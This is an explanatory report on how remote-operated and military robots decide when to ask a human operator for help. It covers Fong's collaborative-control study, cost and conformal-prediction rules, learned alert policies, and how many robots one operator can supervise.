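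The second test took the two robots outdoors on a reconnaissance task, over unfamiliar ground with both fixed and moving hazards. The operator set waypoints and relied on the robots' safeguards. At times both robots had safety questions at once, and the system presented the most urgent one first. For example, both reported reaching a safety limit and asked about changing it. A laboratory robot would normally just stop at such a limit. The researchers reasoned that a person should be able to let a military robot exceed its normal limits, because commanders may accept the loss of a machine if it achieves the mission's goal.

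Fong and colleagues wrote that this was an effective way to work with two robots, and that ranking the questions coordinated them without further effort. They reported no times or error counts, and they did not compare the method with an operator using one robot or using two robots that asked no questions. Two robots also produce few conflicts. Fong and colleagues noted that when one robot occupies the operator for a long time, the others need more autonomy or they will be left waiting for answers.

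### Eight volunteers and a robot with questions

*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes a test of how people react to a robot that asks questions. Eight volunteers, six men and two women aged 23 to 38, used the robot in a cluttered laboratory in Lausanne. None knew the system, but three had experience of remote driving, and six had studied engineering or computer science. The researchers used a questionnaire to sort them into novices and experts. The novices had to explore the laboratory with the robot, while the experts first had to drive it through a narrow doorway.

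The researchers used contextual inquiry, in which an observer watches people work and repeatedly asks them why they do what they do. Each session lasted about an hour. To make sure the robot would have questions, the researchers fed it false sensor readings, such as a rising temperature, and secretly used a remote emergency stop to stall its motors. They chose not to measure workload or performance, because they wanted to learn how people came to use the system. The paper identifies the volunteers by names from *Star Trek*.

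Some volunteers learned the controls methodically, while others rushed to find the system's limits, answered the robot's questions with little thought and made frequent errors. By the end, all could control the robot well, and the researchers saw little difference in skill between novices and experts.

#### Three answers about temperature

At the same point in each session, the robot stopped because of a simulated rise in temperature and asked what its safety level should be. It reported that the current temperature was 21°C. The researchers told the volunteers that the temperature might keep rising and that the robot would suggest only values it rated as safe.

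Chakotay tried to set the level high, assuming this was allowed. Janeway set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". Worf raised it only a little and expected the robot to ask again later. The researchers attributed the difference to personal preference, with some people trusting the robot to do the right thing and others wanting to stay informed.

The difference matters because the robot needed the number as a safety limit. Janeway's answer mostly reflected how much she disliked interruptions, and the software could not detect that. A score for accuracy does not solve the problem, because a person may understand the question and still choose the answer that stops the robot from asking again.

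#### Ignored, missed and repeated questions

To answer a question, an operator had to notice the blinking indicator, tap it and enter a reply. The operator could not drive the robot while answering. Some volunteers left questions unanswered for long periods, especially in tight spaces, and others stopped driving as soon as one appeared. The robot also tended to ask the most questions in tight spaces, so the operator was often busiest when the robot needed an answer.

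Picard was steering through a narrow passage when the simulated temperature rose. The robot asked for a new temperature limit, then whether it could drive through, and how fast it should go in such a cluttered area. Picard answered the first two questions, complained that the messages were annoying, and began ignoring them until the robot would not move without an answer.

Other questions went unanswered because nobody saw them. Janeway missed several and said afterwards that she would have replied at once if she had noticed the indicator. Spock, Uhura and Worf noticed that questions sometimes disappeared, which happened when the questions expired. All three looked at the system's log when the researchers reminded them of it, but they rarely used it after that. Dropping an expired question prevents an outdated answer, but an operator who never reads the log may not find out that the robot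 had been in difficulty.

A more noticeable warning might have caught Janeway's attention, but the researchers were wary of forcing people to respond, because interrupting a task can cause mistakes in it.

The robot repeated its questions because it stopped to ask about its power limit whenever the battery voltage fell below a threshold. The voltage dipped during hard manoeuvres such as turning on the spot, so the robot could ask the same question several times before the reading settled. Chakotay felt that he had already answered it. Neelix compared the messages to spam and began to ignore the blinking indicator, assuming it was probably the same question again. This was dangerous because the indicator blinked the same way for urgent questions.

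Fong and colleagues concluded that people will stop helping if a robot asks too often. They proposed software that, unlike the QueryManager, would take earlier questions and the user's preferences into account. A simpler fix might have been enough for the battery. If the software had averaged the voltage over several seconds, it would probably have asked far fewer questions.

Volunteers also misunderstood the robot's questions. One thought the robot kept asking until it got the answer it wanted, but it kept asking because its safeguards were cautious. Spock assumed that a new command would cancel any earlier questions, and could not understand why the robot often failed to obey. Neelix wanted the picture that came with "Can I drive through?" to show what had prompted the question, and the researchers agreed that it should mark the obstacle or the intended path. The researchers had told most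 volunteers only that the robot might occasionally ask questions, so lack of training may have caused some of this confusion.

The volunteers could also ask the robot three questions, but only Janeway did so more than once. Odo said he expected the robot to raise anything important. If operators think this way in the field, they may assume a robot is working properly because it hasn't reported a problem.

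#### Two users find a way through the door

Two volunteers noticed that the robot asked "Can I drive through?" whenever it was in a tight space. They began to send it towards narrow openings on purpose, wait for the question and answer yes. This got the robot through gaps it could not manage by itself. Fong and colleagues reported that the volunteers who did not discover this trick failed to get through tight passages.

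The designers had meant the question to collect information about an obstacle, but these two volunteers used it as a driving control. This worked well in the laboratory and suggests that people can quickly learn to use a robot's behavior to their advantage. However, a person who has already decided to say yes has little reason to study the picture. If a child or a wire were in the doorway, the operator might not notice, and the robot would still rely on the answer.

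The published thresholds may also explain part of the difference between the volunteers. If the study used them unchanged, novices would never have received "Can I drive through?" and could not have found the trick. Neelix and Picard, whose reactions to that question appear in the paper, both had experience with remote driving.

#### What eight people can show

A small study can reveal that a problem exists. If a fraction *p* of users would run into a problem, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* volunteers is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With eight volunteers, a problem that affects 30% of users will turn up about 94% of the time, but one that affects 5% only about 34%. The study is good evidence that operators can grow tired of questions, miss them or answer them for the wrong reasons, but it could easily have overlooked rarer mistakes, including ones with serious consequences.

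The study cannot show how common these reactions are. Two of the eight volunteers (25%) exploited the driving question, but even if the eight had been a random sample of operators, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 65%. They were not a random sample, and none of them was a soldier under fire. The researchers also chose when to trigger some of the questions, and their own constant questioning may have made the volunteers more impatient with the robot's questions.

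The study also did not test whether collaborative control works better than other methods, since everybody used the same system. Novices said the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they tired of answering, but they also found the questions useful for tracking what the system was doing. Fong and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence did not guarantee a benefit in every case. They suggested a controlled comparison with direct steering, in which researchers would measure workload by how well people performed a second task at the same time.

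### The designers' own reservations

Fong and colleagues identified several weaknesses that more volunteers would not have fixed. Somebody has to choose the thresholds for every question, which becomes difficult as the number of tasks grows. The single expertise score is a small example of the problem, because it treats a geologist and a skilled pilot as equally qualified to judge a rock. They said a practical system would need separate scores for different subjects.

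A system that adapts to its operator is also harder to test, because the same obstacle can lead to different behaviour depending on who is at the console and whether they answer in time. To reproduce a failure, engineers have to recreate those conditions too. This is a serious drawback for a military buyer, who would want to know before deployment what the robot will do.

The robot and the operator each need an accurate idea of what the other can do. When a novice answers a question that affects safety, the robot may have to weigh the answer against other evidence. The operator has to expect that the robot will sometimes not do what they say.

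Fong and colleagues doubted that one person could help many robots individually, and suggested that the robots work in formation so the operator could deal with them as a group. They also wanted ways to motivate people to keep answering, perhaps by choosing questions that were more informative or better matched to the operator's interests.

### What carried over into later systems

The operator of the 2007 Idaho mine-clearing robot also supplied perception the robot lacked, by helping it match an aerial photograph to its own map. The operator did this as a fixed part of preparing the mission, whether or not the robot detected that it was uncertain. The Idaho laboratory also ran experiments on whether the person or the robot should lead.

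Ukraine's ground-robot units, like Fong's group, want to save the operator's attention. The Lava regiment plans to have one dispatcher supervise several vehicles, which would require some way of directing the dispatcher to the vehicle in trouble. One way is to rank requests by urgency, which MDARS already did before Fong's group applied the method to questions. The regiment's account of its 20-kilometre run does not describe the vehicle asking the operator questions, which is the most distinctive part of collaborative control.

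Better perception has made some of the original questions less necessary. Lava's software could interpret camera images, whereas the robot that met the cardboard cat stopped because of a sonar echo and needed a person to interpret the picture. Better perception helps less with questions about how much risk to accept, such as whether to keep driving an overheating vehicle, because the answer depends on how badly somebody needs the delivery.

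## How a robot decides when to ask for help

Fong's robot asked about its battery whenever the voltage fell below a set value, so it repeated the question with every dip. A better rule would have the robot ask only when a person could help. Designers have tried simple sensor thresholds, calculations of the burden of asking, statistical guarantees, and software that learns from past missions which requests were worth making.

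### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger alerts the operator when a measurement stays beyond some limit for a set time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes two such triggers for a robot exploring unfamiliar ground. One sends an alert when the robot has moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds. The other does so when the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds, which detects a robot that keeps moving over ground it has already covered.

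Engineers can test such rules easily, and an operator soon learns what an alert means. But the rules can miss problems, raise false alarms or trigger alerts too late. A supply robot moving at one centimetre a second covers 12 centimetres in 12 seconds, so it never counts as stuck, although it would need almost 28 hours to travel a kilometre. A robot that waits 15 seconds for a truck to pass sets off an unnecessary alert. A robot driving towards a ditch at normal speed sets off no alert until after it has fallen in.

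Changing the limits reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. With a shorter wait, the operator hears about real trouble sooner but also gets more false alarms. Jiang and colleagues point out that fixed rules also ignore how difficult the ground is, whether the robot could recover by itself, and whether help has worked in the past. If a fallen tree blocks the only track, the robot is stuck, but an operator who can only place waypoints may be unable to help.

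### The cost of asking

A more careful rule compares what the robot can expect to lose with and without help. Let *q* be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on alone, *h* the chance that it fails even with help, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of asking. If the robot carries on, its expected loss is *qL*. If it asks, it pays *c* for certain and still has a chance *h* of losing *L*. It should therefore ask when

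*qL* > *hL* + *c*

Suppose the supply robot at the patch of grass has a 10% chance of getting stuck if it decides alone and a 2% chance if the operator looks at a photograph first. Getting stuck is a loss of 100 units, so carrying on alone has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10. If asking a question adds a loss of 5, the expected loss from asking is 0.02 × 100 + 5 = 7, so the robot should ask. If asking adds 9, the total is 11 and the robot should carry on. The two choices are equal when *c*, the loss added by asking, is 8, which is (*q* − *h*)*L*, the expected loss that help prevents.

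The penalty for asking includes the operator's time and the risk to a robot that stands still on an open track while it waits. The loss, *L*, depends on the load. It might be 1,000 if the robot is carrying a wounded soldier instead of water, and the robot should then ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 80.

The rule depends on the difference between *q* and *h*, so a robot that will probably fail should still not ask if the operator cannot improve its chances. Some designs leave *h* out. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019), which models several robots searching for objects with one human operator, assumes the human always detects correctly. That assumption would change the supply robot's decision when the penalty for asking is 9, because the robot would compare 10 with 9 and ask.

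The reasoning comes from the theory of the value of information, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s to calculate how much it is worth to learn something before acting. Kaupp and Makarenko (2008), in *Decision-theoretic human-robot communication*, applied decision theory to what robots and people should tell each other when the operator's time is limited. *Value of Information* (2026) uses the theory to decide both whether to ask and which question to ask. For each possible question, the software averages the benefit over the answers it might get and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value.

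*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that has already failed and must choose a repair. If its diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 11 − 10*p* for acting on that diagnosis and 6 − 1.5*p* for asking first. The second formula allows for an answer that is wrong or that leaves the robot to rely on its own diagnosis. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80%, it should act, because the figures are 4.8 and 3.0.

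These figures include a penalty of 3 for asking the question, which makes 59% the break-even accuracy. If the penalty falls to 1, the robot should ask unless its diagnoses are right at least 82% of the time. At 6 the break-even accuracy drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. A robot that always asks below a fixed level of confidence, whatever the operator is doing, will therefore often be wrong. The robot may also have a third choice, such as taking another reading with its own sensors for a smaller penalty.

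The penalty for asking a question also changes during a mission. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets it high immediately after a question and lowers it steadily to a minimum. A rule like this would have spaced out the battery questions that led one of Fong's volunteers to ignore the indicator. The penalty also rises when one person supervises several tasks, because help with one task uses up attention that another may need, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes for software agents.

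An armed force can decide how much a lost vehicle or a minute of an operator's time is worth. Finding *q* is much harder, because the robot has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Neural networks usually produce a confidence figure with each answer, but answers given with 90% confidence may be right far less than 90% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for using a model's confidence scores without assuming they are accurate. Engineers collect situations where they know the right answer, record how much confidence the model assigned to that answer, and use these records to set a cut-off for new situations.

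*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a well-known system for robots that use a large language model to plan their actions. The US Office of Naval Research funded part of the work, although the robots handled bowls and toy food rather than military equipment. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

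KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The model then assigns a confidence to each letter. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

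#### A worked case with 99 examples

Suppose engineers want to use this method for obstacles on a supply track and will accept an error rate of 15%. They collect 99 examples of past obstacles and label each with the correct response. They then score each example as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct response. A confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and a confidence of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7.

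For *N* examples and an error allowance ε, the engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.85 = 85, so they take the 85th score. If that score is 0.62, the robot will keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

| Option | Confidence at obstacle 1 | Confidence at obstacle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0.51 | 0.86 |
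| Go round | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Options kept | Two | One |
| What the robot does | Asks | Drives through |

The 15% figure follows from how the scores rank. If the new obstacle comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 85 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the robot has kept the correct response. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model assigns less confidence to the correct response, which lowers the confidence an option needs to be kept and makes the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot's plans still met the target, but the share of cases where it needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

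The number of labelled examples limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 99 examples and a 1% error allowance, the engineers have to use the highest score. For anything stricter, the formula requires a score ranked above the highest one in the list, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. An allowance of one error in a thousand needs at least 999 examples. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half, but collecting examples of a thousand real obstacles near a front line would take far longer.

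The 85% is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true figure will usually be between about 77% and 91%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off, which gave them 99% confidence that their own set met the target.

#### Many decisions in a row

A robot on a supply run makes many decisions, and one mistake can end the trip. If each of ten decisions had an independent 85% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 20% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each example task by its worst step.

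Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The arm completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined confidence passed a limit, completed 72% of tasks but asked for help at 72% of steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo. However, KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of the trials, which is too often for an operator with other work to do.

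Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, adapted the method to robots that follow written directions through buildings, where routes differ in length. In their simulation, the robot reached its goal on 71.2% of routes without help. Success rose to 76.9% when it asked at 6.4% of decisions, to 91.1% at 32.3% and to 98.8% at 68.7%. Each extra percentage point of asking raised success by almost 0.9 points between no questions and the lowest rate, but by only about 0.2 points between the middle rate and the highest. The simulator always supplied the correct move, so help from a real operator would have raised success less.

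### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument works only if new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples. When Feliren and colleagues drew both from the same pool of routes, the share of routes on which the robot kept the correct move at every step matched the target almost exactly. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, only one of six combinations of software and task exceeded the target. Military robots often enter unfamiliar places, and shelling can change familiar ones overnight.

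A calibrated planner can still meet its target in new surroundings. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner in one simulated world and tested it in a smaller one with different objects. Two versions of the planner produced correct plans in 95.1% and 98.1% of 80 missions, against a target of 95%. But the tasks were of the same four kinds as before, and nobody can know in advance whether a planner will do as well in another new place.

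An enemy creates a worse problem because the guarantee covers only the average case. Suppose nine obstacles in ten are grass and one is wire hidden in grass. A robot that keeps the correct response for 95% of the grass and none of the wire is right 85.5% of the time, so it meets its target while failing at every wire. An enemy who notices this will put out more wire. Once half the obstacles are wire, the robot with the same software is right only 47.5% of the time.

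Researchers have partial remedies. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction that stays valid as long as the new conditions differ from the old by no more than an amount engineers choose beforehand. Choosing a larger amount generally makes the robot keep more options and ask more questions. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model. They found that including such attacks in the calibration data can keep the error rate close to its target over a range of attack strengths. However, an enemy may use a stronger or different kind of attack than the engineers tried.

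KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, meaning that *h* is zero except when the correct option is missing. That assumption is risky, as Fong's volunteer showed by setting a temperature limit "really high" to avoid more questions. Ren and colleagues also assume that the planner has a correct description of nearby objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. A supply robot could choose the right route around a crater but slide in while following it.

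### Asking less often

Most later work tries to keep a guarantee like KnowNo's while having the robot ask fewer questions. Wang and colleagues did this by repeatedly recalculating the cut-off during training and penalising the model whenever a strong wrong option stayed in the set beside the right one. At a 95% target, their planner needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% for the same model with ordinary training. At an 85% target, the rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%. Before any training on the task, the model had needed help at every step, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which made the model better at the task.

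Robots can also ask for less demanding kinds of help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that predicts the results of ten possible movements before it acts. A second model compares these results with the instruction, and it can also choose "none of the above". If several results seem to fit, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to steer it through the movement, and its software learns from the correction. The method does not assume, as KnowNo does, that the robot can always carry out the chosen plan.

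With the new method, people intervened for 6% of the time steps when the arm had to place a cup in a bin, counting each spoken question as one step. The rate was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help because several copies of its control software disagreed. In a harder task, fitting a block into a hole, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. The new method had only a small advantage over a watching person in the second task, but these figures leave out the effort of watching, which a military supervisor most needs to reduce.

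A third approach trains a separate predictor to recognise when the robot is about to make a mistake. *INSIGHT* (2025) does this for models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, using the uncertainty in each small piece of the model's output. It uses conformal prediction mainly as a baseline, and argues that robots whose actions unfold over time need methods designed for them.

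Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained their predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's. To choose the cut-off for asking for help, they ran complete practice tasks at many settings and counted the failures. They kept the settings with few enough failures to give strong evidence that the true failure rate met the target, then chose the one at which the robot asked for help least often.

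In simulated tasks with one model, the robot succeeded 72.0% of the time and asked for help at 49.0% of decisions. With two other ways of measuring uncertainty, it asked at about 59% of decisions but succeeded less often, at 68.1% and 70.2%. A robot that asked equally often but at random moments succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a robot that never asked, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right moments to ask.

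Liu and colleagues also stored the expert's corrections for the robot to consult later, and over successive rounds the robot asked for help less often and completed more tasks successfully. Each update changed the robot's behaviour, so they had to calibrate it again on fresh tasks to keep the guarantee. A unit in the field would need time and a safe place to do the same.

### A learned policy for asking

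In most of these experiments, a simulator or another program gave the help. Jiang and colleagues, of Monash University and the Australian research agency CSIRO, also tested their method with 20 people and a real robot outdoors. The robot explored by itself, and a remote operator could place a waypoint to get it out of trouble.

At each moment, the software chooses between carrying on and sending an alert. It bases this choice on a short history of the robot's speed, position changes, explored area and time since the last alert, together with maps of how hard the nearby ground is to cross. The history can show whether a slow robot is coming to a halt or starting to move again, which a single reading cannot.

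#### Two estimates and a reward

The software learns to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot will make if left alone and how helpful an intervention would be. The researchers measured helpfulness by how much new ground the robot covered after a person stepped in. The two estimates correspond roughly to *q* and *h* in the cost rule, except that high values mean good prospects instead of failure. They affect alerts only indirectly. Learning to make them shapes the software's internal representation of the situation, which a separate part of the software uses to compare the long-term value of asking for help with that of carrying on.

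The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. They used records of 134 simulated missions, so the policy never had to practise on a live operator. The reward worked as follows:

- The policy earned 1 point whenever the explored area grew and lost 1 when it did not.
- If an alert led to an intervention and then to progress, the policy earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new ground the robot covered. If no progress followed, it lost 1.
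- If nobody responded to an alert and the robot made progress anyway, the policy lost 1 point because the alert had been unnecessary. If the robot stayed stuck, the policy earned 1 because the alert had been justified.

This reward might teach the policy to send alerts when the robot needs no help, because an alert followed by help earns at least 6 points even if the robot would have escaped by itself a moment later. To check how much the help contributed, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. In the later trial, the policy also sent fewer alerts than the fixed triggers.

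#### The simulation

The researchers first compared the policy with other rules in 100 simulated missions on new maps. The simulated users answered immediately. Half placed waypoints as experts had in an earlier study, and half as novices had. The other rules included the fixed triggers and a simple rule based only on the two estimates, under which the robot asked for help when predicted progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. The comparison also included LinUCB, a standard learning method that treats each decision separately and doesn't plan ahead.

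| Rule for asking | Area with expert help (m²) | Area per alert, expert (m²) | Area with novice help (m²) | Area per alert, novice (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers | 199.0 | 8.3 | 189.7 | 4.7 |
| Two estimates alone | 218.6 | 14.6 | 205.4 | 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 16.8 | 205.8 | 13.2 |
| Learned policy | 232.0 | 21.1 | 217.0 | 16.7 |

The simple rule with two estimates achieved more than half of the learned policy's gain in area over the fixed triggers. A designer who wants a rule that people can inspect might reasonably settle for it. Removing the estimates from the learned policy reduced the area to 220.2 square metres with expert help and 198.6 with novice help. With novice help, this was worse than the simple rule.

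#### The trial with 20 people

In the physical trial, each of the 20 participants supervised a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in three ten-minute sessions. The robot sent no alerts in one session, used the fixed triggers in another, and used the learned policy in the third. The order was random. Participants watched the robot on a map and decided whether to place a waypoint. Meanwhile, they had to check a stream of photographs and accept or reject the robot's labels for the objects in them, so they could not watch the map all the time.

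| Average result | No alerts | Fixed triggers | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with fixed triggers and 19% more than with no alerts. It also sent 37% fewer alerts than with the triggers, and the policy seems to have cut mostly unproductive ones. With fixed triggers, the robot sent 17 alerts on average, of which about eight led to help and progress and nine did not. With the learned policy, it sent 10.7, of which about seven did and four did not.

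Participants rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire. Their ratings were lowest with the learned policy, and the differences from both other conditions were statistically significant. Participants said that with alerts they did not have to watch the map continuously, and that alerts were most useful when they were busy with the photographs. The difference in recovery time was not quite statistically significant.

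Neither trust nor participants' ratings of the alerts' usefulness changed significantly. Trust was slightly higher with the fixed triggers. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because people could easily understand an alert that came when the robot had visibly stopped. With only 20 participants, the difference may also be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can time requests for help better than two fixed limits. It does not settle whether the full policy is worth its complexity, because the researchers did not test the simple rule with two estimates on the real robot. Most participants were novices, and they all did one task in one environment. The researchers also could not tell from the logs which kinds of failure the policy handled well. The reward counted only explored ground, so a robot could still earn it while entering an ambush. A military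 version would also need to account for the robot being seen or destroyed.

### Confidently wrong

All these rules need some sign of trouble before the robot asks for help, and there is none when the robot is confidently wrong. Suppose the supply robot's software classifies an overgrown wire fence as grass with a confidence of 0.97. The robot is moving at normal speed, so no fixed trigger applies. The software puts the chance of failure at 1%, so the cost rule advises against asking, whatever cost it assigns to asking. Only one option passes the conformal cut-off of 0.38, and a learned policy predicts good progress, so neither of these methods asks for help. The robot drives into the wire, and the first alert comes about 10 seconds later, because the explored area has stopped growing.

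Calibration can expose this kind of error if it is common in the examples. The untrained model that Wang and colleagues tested was consistently confident in wrong actions, so calibration made it ask at every step. But if the overgrown fence is unlike anything in the examples, the cut-off won't account for it. Even in familiar situations, in some of the 15% of cases where the engineers accept an error, the only option left will be the wrong one, and the robot will act on it without asking.

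Evidence from software agents suggests that long tasks make the problem worse. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked language-model agents how confident they were during tasks of up to 50 steps. Their answers did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averages across all steps also hid overconfidence late in the task. A robot near the end of a long route may therefore be less reliable than its average record suggests.

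A second sensor that fails in different ways can sometimes reveal the mistake, for example when a laser and a sonar give conflicting readings of an obstacle. Otherwise, a person has to check the picture without a prompt from the robot. Participants in Jiang's trial liked the alerts partly because they no longer had to check the picture unprompted.

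## How many robots one operator can supervise

An operator who can rely on a robot to ask for help doesn't have to watch it constantly and can supervise others too. Armed forces have a strong interest in this because many uncrewed systems still need more than one person per machine. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien) reports that a Predator aircraft took a crew of three. Sandia National Laboratories' undated project page *One-Control Many* describes a control system meant to let one operator run three to six ground and air vehicles.

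### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The number of robots one operator can handle at once is called the fan-out. The usual estimate of it starts from two quantities, neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to the robot before leaving it alone again.

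Suppose a supply robot drives by itself for 180 seconds on average before it needs help, and the operator takes 20 seconds to help it. The whole cycle lasts 200 seconds and occupies the operator for 20 of them, so ten robots fit into it. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

When each robot can drive by itself for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can supervise 180/20 + 1 = 10 robots. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine drive by themselves. Helping those nine takes 180 seconds, so the operator finishes when the first robot needs help again.

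Neglect time and interaction time depend on more than the robot. Neglect time is shorter on rough ground or when a commander demands better performance. A confusing display lengthens the interaction time, because the operator has to work out what is wrong before fixing it.

Neglect time must also be time when the operator can look away. On the Lava regiment's supply run, software drove 93% of the route, but the operator supervised throughout, so the run does not show that anyone could have neglected the vehicle for even a minute. It therefore does not support the fan-out of about 14 that the 93% figure would give if the share of distance were treated as a share of time.

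### Why ten robots are too many

One operator can supervise at most ten such robots, because ten take up all of the operator's time. Even reaching ten requires the robots to need help in strict rotation, but real robots get stuck at irregular times. When two need help at once, one has to wait, and the operator can't recover the time spent idle earlier.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

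fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time includes time in a queue and time before the operator notices that a robot needs help. It excludes the time the operator spends thinking about the robot's problem, which is already part of the interaction time. If waiting adds 25 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 180/45 + 1 = 5.

The wait depends on the number of robots, so it can't be set at 25 seconds in advance, but a standard queueing model can estimate it. The table assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 180 and 20 seconds, and that the operator notices every request and answers them in order.

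| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help (seconds) | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 56% | 14 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 64% | 19 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 71% | 25 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 40 | 4.0 |

Eight robots would cause a wait of 25 seconds, and at that wait the formula gives a limit of only five robots. With five robots, the wait drops to 10 seconds and the limit rises to almost seven. The number of robots and the limit match at about six. Different patterns of trouble would give a different answer, so a unit has to find its own limit by simulation or trial.

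The revised formula is more a cautious rule than an exact measure of the operator's time, because a robot waiting in a queue does not keep the operator busy. One person could still run ten of these robots, but each would work about 75% of the time instead of the 90% that the simple formula implies. That may be acceptable for robots that wait behind a wall but not for those on an open road. Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not an exact prediction.

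They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, the operator passes 70% with eight robots. Ranking requests by urgency, as Fong's QueryManager did, determines which robot waits but doesn't give the operator more time.

Average workload can be a misleading guide to how many robots one operator can supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects such as a brush or a test tube would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, an operator who was busy 100% of the time could supervise about 32 robots on the most demanding task and 118 on the easiest. But the estimate comes from measurements of one robot at a time, and the paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waits.

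### Waiting for an operator who hasn't noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment and found that queues were the smaller problem. Twelve people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew their planned routes on their own, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, give the commands to arm and fire. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

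The researchers gave four groups different amounts of help. One group had a table of times and targets, and another had the same information as a coloured timeline. The third group's software also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. The fourth group's software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Aircraft waiting in a queue for the operator's attention waited 35 seconds on average. When an aircraft needed attention but the operator was not working on anything, the wait averaged 264 seconds. In the busier session, these lapses made up 72% of all waiting time, which includes the time operators spent solving problems. Typically, the operator had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had failed to redirect one that was flying into a threat area.

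Counting the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% for the group with automatic firing and by up to 67% for the others. The suggestions made matters worse for the third group in the busier session, because people became so absorbed in tidying up the future schedule that they lost track of what the aircraft were doing. Each group had only three people, so the comparison between kinds of software is weak, but the experiment shows that a robot can wait a long time even when the operator is free to help.

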